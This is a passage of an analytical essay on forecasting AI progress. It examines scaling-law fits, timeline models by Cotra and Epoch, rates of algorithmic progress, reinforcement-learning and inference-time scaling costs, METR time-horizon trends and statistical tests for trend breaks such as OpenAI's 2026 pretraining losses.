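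If the loss floor E in a scaling law is the true unpredictability of human text, then the excess loss, L − E, is the average evidence per token that the text came from a model. An ideal judge who wants to be 90% sure needs evidence totalling ln 9, or about 2.2, so must read roughly 2.2/(L − E) tokens. Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.156 by Epoch's refit, so about 14 tokens would be enough.

Epoch's median guess was that a person needs 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, or about 750 for Chinchilla. For a transformative model, it set the requirement at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint near 21,000. At the midpoint, an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens, so excess loss has to fall to about 0.0055. Epoch used Hoffmann's formula to convert this loss into compute, and projections of algorithms, prices and spending to convert the compute into a date. It treated the requirement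 as a soft upper bound, since AI might transform science without imitating scientists perfectly. The published version has a median of 2029.

Reducing the excess loss from 0.156 to 0.0055 means halving it almost five times. Each halving takes about 91 times as much compute with the constants Hoffmann's team printed, and about 49 times as much with Epoch's refit. On the central values above, the total requirement is near 3 × 10^34 FLOP with the printed constants and near 10^32 with the refit. The two sets of constants describe existing models fairly similarly, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach the target differ by a factor of several hundred.

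Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* replaced the constants in Epoch's code with the revised ones. The code's assumptions differ somewhat from those of the published model. With the new constants, the median compute requirement for transformative AI fell from about 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, the median arrival date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the chance of arrival by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%.

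At 3.6-fold annual growth, two orders of magnitude take 3.6 years. The notebook's ten-year shift is probably larger because its forecast assumes that spending grows more slowly as it approaches a maximum share of world output and that algorithmic gains level off. Each order of magnitude takes longer once growth slows, so the conversions in the table hold only while the present pace lasts.

Other guesses affected the forecast even more than the fit did. In the version of the published model that Convergence Analysis tried, the median was 2033. It moved to 2057 when they required a model to fool its judge for ten times as long, and to 2076 when they assumed that human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal ones. A developer could also reach the target without being able to tell, because an excess loss of 0.0055 is less than a fifth of the refit's standard error on the loss floor.

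### The parameter that did more damage

Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch's data, puts the figure at about 200%, which means tripling every year.

Cotra had warned readers about this number, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is a halving every 16 months, or a gain of nearly 70% a year. She assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, reasoning that researchers cannot optimise directly for a transformative model that nobody has built. Her adjustment made the error worse, but the unadjusted figure would still have been far too low. According to Astral Codex Ten, this was because matching AlexNet was an easy task with few gains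 left, while progress at the frontier was faster.

The medium-horizon anchor is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches the anchor about 20 years after 2020. Replacing 30% with 200%, and changing nothing else, raises the growth to about 8.3-fold a year and shortens the wait to 12 years, bringing the date forward by eight years. The largest Chinchilla adjustment, the replica's 2.5 orders of magnitude, delays the date by 2.5 to 4.5 years, and the more defensible adjustment at fixed loss moves it by at most a year.

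Chinchilla changed the distance to the target once, while the underestimate of algorithmic gains compounded. Each year the measured gain exceeded the assumed one by a factor of 2.3, so after seven years the accumulated error was larger than the replica's entire revision.

Horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty, turned out to matter less. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. The rate of algorithmic progress got far less scrutiny and entered the calculation as a fixed trend, without a distribution of its own.

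John Crox, who checked Davidson's model against Epoch's data in 2025, found a similar sensitivity. Using the measured growth rates moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. A higher estimate of how much research AI could already automate then moved it to around 2030.

### Why there may be no single rate

The corrected figure of 200% is uncertain. It agrees with the three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. But Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, guessed tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a 16- to 60-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. Better data would narrow this range, but some of the disagreement may come from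 treating algorithmic progress as a single number.

Some algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning they help large training runs more than small ones. Suppose an old design's excess loss falls with training compute C as C^-0.08 and a new design's falls as C^-0.10 (both exponents are invented). To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^1.25, so the efficiency gain grows as C^0.25. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the measured gain rises 42% a year even without further inventions.

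Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in real designs. They first removed modern improvements from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their combined effect was smaller than the product of their separate effects. Removing them all hardly changed the slope of the scaling curve.

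They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, and found different slopes. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule improves efficiency by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's split contributes another factor of 3.7 and everything else they counted a factor of 2.6, which multiply to a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the gain.

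The measured rate of progress then depends on the architecture used as the baseline. For a series of modern mixture-of-experts models trained with increasing compute, efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers, which is a rate of zero.

These totals come from a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Ho, commenting on an earlier version, called the extrapolation heroic and argued that better training data explains much of the measured progress. He noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependence cannot easily explain.

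How much the effect distorts a forecast depends on how the forecaster measured the rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a future where AI systems improve their own algorithms while hardware stays nearly constant. Rates measured while compute was growing will be too high for that case. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests its 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, it measures a 2.5-fold gain.

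The bias is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. It would be much larger if the company judged a method after a thousandfold increase. Davidson guesses that companies compare successive models roughly as in the first case, and concludes that scale-dependence probably does not slow progress significantly. He asks them to publish the figures that would show whether he is right.

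Long-range forecasts like Cotra's depend on growth in both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and these two rates may not be independent. The 63% annual efficiency gain over LSTMs assumes that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If compute only doubled each year, the same relationship would give a gain of about 27%. A forecaster who lowered the growth rate for compute but not for algorithmic efficiency would therefore still predict too early a date.

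## What did inference-time and reinforcement-learning scaling change?

Chinchilla changed how developers divided their training compute, but nearly all of it still went to pretraining. In late 2024, developers began to get large gains from using compute for reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining and for longer reasoning each time someone runs the model. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas don't include either of these uses.

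### The slowdown reports of 2024

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, most of the industry expected larger models to keep bringing large improvements. In late 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, describes how abruptly opinion turned, even among prominent believers in scaling such as Ilya Sutskever.

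A power law already implies shrinking gains, so disappointing models do not show that the loss law had failed. Suppose the excess loss is 0.30 and falls with compute at an exponent of 0.15. The next three tenfold increases in compute would lower loss by 0.088, 0.062 and 0.044. A large, well-executed training run whose loss came out above the prediction would be evidence against the law. A model can also disappoint because good text is scarce, because the run was badly tuned, or because lower loss no longer brings the skills that customers want.

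The reports were better evidence about where companies would invest next, since a company that doubts its next big pretraining run has a reason to use the compute elsewhere. Caution was sensible even on that question. Narayanan and his co-authors advised giving less weight to insiders' views, because insiders have an incentive to say what suits their commercial interests (same essay, quoted in Willison, 2024).

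### How a reasoning model learns to use more compute

Researchers call a reasoning model's intermediate steps its chain of thought. Developers train models to produce useful chains of thought by giving them problems whose solutions a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical set-up. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If a correct answer earns 1 and four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts score +0.75 and the others −0.25. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. The model learns nothing from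 problems it always or never solves, because every attempt's reward equals the average.

Chains of thought get longer under this procedure even though it doesn't reward length directly. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the fact that many models are better at checking an answer than at producing one. If each guess has a 20% chance of being right and the model can always recognise a correct answer, ten independent guesses in the same chain succeed 89% of the time. The extra guesses don't help if the model can't check them.

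Setlur's team tested this on a small Llama model. In Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the model could check its work fairly well, and RL produced longer answers and higher accuracy as the token limit rose. In multiplication of long numbers, where the model was bad at checking its work, accuracy levelled off. When the team first taught the model to verify its multiplications, longer reasoning helped there too. Penalising failed attempts also helped, because it made short failures less likely and longer attempts that included another check more likely.

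Researchers disagree about how much RL creates new abilities and how much it makes existing ones more reliable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that RL often raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On one puzzle task that the original model rarely solved, both measures rose, and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts went from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in 16 samples from the original model, though it might have appeared if more samples had been taken.

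Chess gives a clearer view because every move can be scored. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human games and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it made correct moves more likely even when the model had given them less than a 5% probability, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. Forecasters are therefore probably too pessimistic if they expect RL gains to run out once a model reliably does what it could already do.

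### Straight lines with exponential costs

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with RL compute on one chart and with compute per question on the other. Both charts had a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which a straight line means

score = a + b log₁₀ C

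Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points to a model's score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that a hundredfold increase in compute per question raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%, or about 30 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, each ten-point gain requires about 2.15 times as much compute. Going from 20% to 30% adds about 1.2 times the compute used at 20%, and going from 70% to 80% adds about 54 times that amount.

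The main example in the philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) is OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which scored 88% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. The best result from its predecessor, o1, was 32%. The high-compute version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. Ord estimated that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, so it would take five years to fall by a factor of 1,000. He concluded that OpenAI had shown early what would be affordable around 2030. If costs instead fall five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI later estimated, the wait is three to four years.

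Researchers get much the same straight line on such a chart by sampling thousands of answers from an ordinary model and keeping the best one, so the line does not show that a model reasons well. A steeper line or a higher plateau would be more impressive, but detecting either requires testing the old and new models at overlapping levels of compute, which OpenAI did not do for its ARC-AGI chart.

Accuracy appeared to rise more slowly with RL compute than with compute per question. On the o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, so Ord calculated that matching the rise from 20% to 80% seen with compute per question would take a 10,000-fold increase. Epoch AI doubts that figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the charts had few data points, and better RL algorithms can change the slope. In Khatri's experiments, the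 best method had over twice the slope of a common older one.

### Did the gains come from spending more per task?

In October 2025, Ord tried to separate the contributions of RL and longer chains of thought in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He studied Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7, assuming that its starting point was the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, then drew a line through the points to estimate its score if it had used only as many tokens as the older model. He attributed the difference between the two models' scores at equal token counts to RL, and the rest of the gain to longer chains of thought.

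| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder contest maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH benchmark, the longer chains of thought used up to 30 times as many tokens. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated that RL alone and the longer chains contributed about equally to the gains. They measured RL's contribution using Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking turned off, but Ord pointed out that even in that mode the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor.

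Ord's calculation covers one pair of models, and the split depends partly on how the gains are attributed. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the gains in the third column also needed RL. Ord accepts that RL made the longer chains productive, but he is concerned that a company pays for RL once and for the tokens every time someone uses the model.

In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* extended the argument to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. It used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to calculate hourly costs, dividing the cost of reaching a given time horizon by its length. At their cheapest, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs were much higher near the limit of what each model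 could do. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence because the chart had few models and METR had estimated OpenAI's costs from the prices of o1.

AI bills can rise because models use more compute on the same task or because they take on larger tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for separating the two in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model should use more tokens on a ten-hour task than on a one-hour task, just as a person would charge more for it. On this view, only an increase in cost relative to a human doing the same task should count as inference scaling. Redwood Research suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came at a steady fraction of human cost, with exceptions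 such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's charts use invented data, so it doesn't show how much of the rise in cost was due to inference scaling.

A later post on Redwood Research's blog compared the cost of using AI models with the cost of human labour on the same tasks. For each model in METR's data, it took the completed tasks that were close in length to the model's time horizon and divided the estimated token cost by what a human would have cost. The ratio was about 3% for current frontier models and showed no upward trend. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than a set fraction of human labour, the time horizon still doubled about every three months, whether the limit was a quarter of the human cost or one thirty-second.

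The same post explains why Ord's hourly figures are so much higher. They are based on the maximum a model may spend on any task, which has to cover the longest and most expensive tasks that contribute to the estimated horizon. GPT-5's successes on one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, but it needed a limit of over $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Dividing the limit by the horizon overstated the typical cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. One weakness of the reply is that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failures raised the costs of several reasoning models but produced no upward trend.

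Redwood's calculation is more convincing for time horizons because it uses the cost of individual tasks. But it does not refute Ord's result for Sonnet 3.7. The benchmark questions in that comparison stayed the same, so using 30 times as many tokens raised the cost relative to a human. Both findings can be right if the first reasoning models improved a lot from extra spending per task and later models improved without much further increase in relative cost.

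Evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) partly supports Redwood. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs for cyber and software tasks grow roughly in proportion to the time the tasks take a skilled human. But its rounded examples grow faster than that, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. If that pattern holds for very long tasks, the agent's cost as a fraction of the human's could start to rise.

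### Why the source of the gains matters

Developers can rapidly increase an input they have barely used, but only until it reaches a normal level. If spending per task is 3% of human cost, it can rise about 33-fold before a model costs as much as the person it replaces. If all progress came from tripling that fraction each year, it would reach 100% in just over three years. Progress made while the fraction stays constant does not face this limit, so it can continue for as long as training and algorithms keep improving.

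The cost of reaching a given level of performance is also falling. Epoch AI compared two models that scored 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and although each token was more expensive, the total cost was a third of o4-mini's. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold per year. Epoch warns that the smaller models responsible for many price cuts may do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the true decline could be slower.

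Inference compute can also replace only some training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. Performance stops rising past a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at any level of inference compute, so the best results still need both.

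### Scaling past what the model saw in training

The benefit of extra compute depends on where the curve flattens. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that stop improving once they reach the compute per task used in training from models that keep improving past that point. He calls the continued improvement *compute extrapolation*. If a model never used more than 100,000 tokens on a task during training, letting it use a million might add nothing or help a great deal.

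Tillman sets the boundary, N, so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. A single enormous training task therefore does not move the boundary, since the model would have learned little from it. He then proposes two measures. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope p compares the gains beyond N with the gains that the earlier trend f would have predicted:

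score at C = f(N) + p[f(C) − f(N)]

For example, suppose a model gains 20 points with each tenfold increase in tokens and reaches 60% at N = 100,000 tokens. The trend predicts 80% at a million tokens. If the model scores 70% there, it has gained half the predicted 20 points, so p is 0.5 at that length. If it stops improving at two million tokens, which is 20 times N, its ceiling is 20.

Early reasoning models seem to have stopped improving close to the token limit used in their training. In 2025 Setlur and colleagues gave several open models about one and a half to two times that limit and found almost no gain on AIME between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Their own method raises problem difficulty and the token limit together during training. A small model trained this way on at most 16,000 tokens kept improving up to 32,000. In the Countdown experiments, models kept improving at 8 to 16 times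 their training limit, but in multiplication without good checking, 16 times the compute added at most two points. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) trains models with a short token limit specifically so that they can use a much longer one.

Tillman believes that the leading companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before his November 2026 essay, and perhaps only in some domains. AISI's results fit that view. About 8% of its cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and the latest models were still improving above 100 million. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. This is probably because an agent can check its work by running code or testing an exploit, but gets little feedback on medical advice. But AISI's curves cannot prove extrapolation by Tillman's definition, because outsiders do not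 know how much compute the companies used per task in training.

The token budget used in testing also affects measured trends. AISI found that raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased frontier models' time horizon on cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If users are willing to pay for the larger budget, a forecaster who uses a fixed, small one will underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving.

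### Fitting a law to reinforcement learning

Researchers have tried to give RL the kind of predictive formula that pretraining has. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so Khatri and colleagues used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply performance rises around that point. After experiments that took over 400,000 GPU-hours in total, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted performance over the next 50,000.

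The ceiling on RL performance depends on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. So a curve fitted to one company's method is weak evidence of the limits of RL in general.

The ceiling is also hard to find before a run gets near it, because the middle of an S-curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis. The table compares the S-curve with its tangent at the midpoint, assuming a possible gain of 40 points and a B of 1.

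| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Gain on the S-curve | Gain on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 points | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 26.7 points | 26.9 points |
| 10 | 36.4 points | 43.0 points |
| 100 | 39.6 points | 66.1 points |

The difference is far too small to see in noisy data at twice the midpoint, but the line has already passed the ceiling by ten times the midpoint.

Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-curve to two RL runs through step 200, and both explained over 99% of the variation on average. They then continued the runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The model trained only on maths followed the straight line more closely. The one trained on maths and code began to level off, as the S-curve predicted, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that both formulas approximate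 the same learning process over a limited range. A good fit to either one is therefore no evidence about whether a plateau is near.

Shen and colleagues avoided estimating the ceiling and connected RL to the older law instead. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL on chess, they fitted

R = f(L) + g(N, T)(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Models with lower pretraining loss performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the highest level of compute. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on maths text showed the same pattern.

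If this holds for frontier models, pretraining loss remains a useful predictor only among models with similar amounts of RL. That would explain how GPT-4o and o3 could have about the same loss but very different capability scores. However, the evidence comes from models thousands of times cheaper than those at the frontier. Shen's team also describes the fitted slopes as a local trend, because the slopes shrink as a model nears solving a whole benchmark.

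### Where the compute went

RL began as a small part of training. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Tenfold increases in RL compute add little to total training compute only while RL's share is small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total. A second adds 82%, and a third multiplies the total by 5.5. A commenter on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* thought that RL might already be catching up with pretraining in GPU-time during 2025, and warned that trends measured across the change would probably have a different slope afterwards. In Shen's chess experiments, the best share for RL also rose with the total budget,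 from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, which suggests that developers should continue to increase both RL and pretraining compute.

The boundary between training and inference is also less clear now, since most of the work in RL is running the model to generate attempts. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* separates inference at deployment, which serves a user's request, from inference during training, which produces data to improve a model. A company that spends $3,000 on one hard problem for a customer has to spend it again on the next problem. But if it uses the solution as training data, a later model may solve similar problems cheaply.

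Forecasters drew opposite conclusions from these changes. *Slowdown After 2028* predicted that training compute would grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that crucial capabilities might then take decades if RL mostly brought out what pretrained models could already do. Tillman thinks longer chains of thought probably caused the recent acceleration in general capabilities, and expects compute extrapolation to add to it. In October 2025, Ord wrote that the scaling-up of pretraining had "stalled out". Four months later, OpenAI's pretraining loss on its own code began to fall about seven times faster, and forecasters who had ruled out pretraining as a source of growth had to add it back to their models.

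## How can anyone tell a real break from noise or a one-off jump?

A trend break is useful to a planner only if it helps predict models that did not exist when the forecaster fitted the trend. A close fit to past models is weak evidence that the break is real, because anyone can improve a fit by adding a bend. The faster progress that came with reasoning models and the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from February 2026 are two recent episodes with enough published data to test.

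### Why a bend always improves the fit

Suppose a forecaster replaces the straight line y = p + qt with a line that can bend at time T:

y = p + qt + g · max(0, t − T)

Setting g to zero gives the straight line, so the best bent line can never fit worse than the best straight one. Random noise will nearly always make it fit a little better, so a better fit doesn't by itself prove that the break is real.

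One common remedy is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. For n data points, k parameters and a total squared error of S, it is

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

and lower scores are better. A bend adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope. With 13 data points, the number of models in OpenAI's series, the bend has to cut the squared error by about a third to earn its place. With 100 points, a cut of 9% is enough.

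Even this penalty is too lenient if the forecaster looks at the chart before choosing the date. Suppose each possible date has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm. Ten independent dates would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

### Predicting models the curve has not seen

Epoch AI's April 2026 study judged eight candidate curves by their predictions on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. Three of the candidates used straight lines: a single line, a line with one bend if BIC justified it, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five steepened gradually, and the most extreme, a hyperbola,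 reaches infinity on a finite date.

The method, expanding-window cross-validation, tests how well each curve would have predicted later models from the data available at the time. For ECI, the researchers fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later ones and recorded the errors. They then added one more model to the data and repeated this. They had decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months. A curve with a bend that only fits noise predicts poorly, because the next models don't share that noise.

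The researchers also checked whether removing a single model would change the winner. They repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting the data, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster.

The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the measures. But on any one of these, several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the estimate of two to three times the old pace is only rough. WeirdML V2, the measure that showed no acceleration, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these.

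Cross-validation can't correct for hindsight in the choice of candidates. By April 2026, forecasters knew that reasoning models had mattered, but in June 2024 they had no reason to fit a separate trend line for them. The study is therefore good evidence that progress accelerated, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have known at the time. The three accelerating measures also rely heavily on maths and programming, where computers can check the answers, so they don't confirm the acceleration independently.

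Evidence with different sources of error would add more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at revenue, researchers' productivity and compute prices as well as benchmarks, and found mixed signs. Revenue was accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Compute prices might have been rising, as they would if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips.

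### A forecast that later models broke

The time horizon allows a simpler test, because METR published a trend before later models departed from it. In March 2025, leading models had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it doubled every seven months. Extending that trend by 20 months gives about seven hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with 3.5 months in METR's previous update.

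Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The old forecast was too low by a factor of almost four, and measuring that error didn't require choosing a breakpoint. The comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

The time horizon also depends on how long each task takes a person, which METR often estimates from only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every time horizon H is wrong by the same factor k, then

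log(kH) = log k + log H

An error that affects all task lengths equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, those people would have finished sooner than typical workers, and the latest time horizon estimates would be too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

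The scale itself is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have exaggerated progress while leading models were crossing that range, and may account for part of the acceleration in 2024. It can't explain the fast doubling after March 2025, because leading models had already passed that range.

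### A jump and a faster pace look alike at first

A forecaster may be sure that something has changed without knowing whether the change is a level shift or a slope change. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. It then either jumps five points and resumes its old pace (a level shift) or starts rising by 30 points a year with no jump (a slope change).

| Months after the change | Points above old trend, after a jump | Points above old trend, at double pace | Difference |
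|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

A model released after four months can't help distinguish the two changes, however accurately anyone measures it. After eight months, the scores expected under each change differ by five points, which is close to the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4. With a few new models a year, a forecaster might need most of a year to determine which change happened.

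Waiting is risky when the faster pace is the dangerous one. After four months, it makes sense to keep both trend lines and work out the date each one implies.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

The 13 losses OpenAI published in November 2026 go back to GPT-3.5, and all were measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year before that month and 0.156 a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now says the fall became four to ten times faster, depending on the fit.

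The later line implies a fall of about 0.12 in nine months, compared with less than 0.02 at the old pace. A further fall of 0.08 would take six months if the new pace lasts, but more than three and a half years at the old one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that just before the break, GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. Loss began to fall steadily with GPT-5.3 and continued to fall through GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal model. METR left the internal model out of its fit, so its loss is a small independent sign that the trend was continuing.

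#### Could the measurement be wrong?

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. A tokenizer that divides the same text into fewer tokens makes each token harder to predict. Suppose a sample has 1,000 tokens and a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If the new tokenizer divides the sample into 950 tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 900, but its loss per token rises to 0.947, a difference as large as two years of change under the old trend.

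This could make the early line too flat by hiding progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But the change happened in 2024, so it cannot have caused the fall in 2026.

The held-out sample is also small, as OpenAI concedes, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it. Every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect all the scores in much the same way, which makes the trend across several models more reliable than any single score.

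A change in training data is harder to rule out. A developer that adds more code to its training text will lower its model's loss on code, perhaps without improving the model elsewhere. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the mix as one likely source of gains. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares models trained on different data by their benchmark scores rather than their loss on a fixed dataset. In its small-scale experiments, better data from 2019 to 2025 improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better models improved it 3.7-fold. If OpenAI's recent gains also came mostly from data, its models' loss on the company's own code could overstate general progress.

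#### Recovery after a stall

The main criticism of METR's analysis is that it left out an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime to train larger models in quick succession. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, but doesn't insist that it is true.

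The scaling law itself gives some support to this account. If L = E + K/C^α, and effective compute C grows by a factor g each year, then the loss falls each year by roughly

α(L − E) ln g

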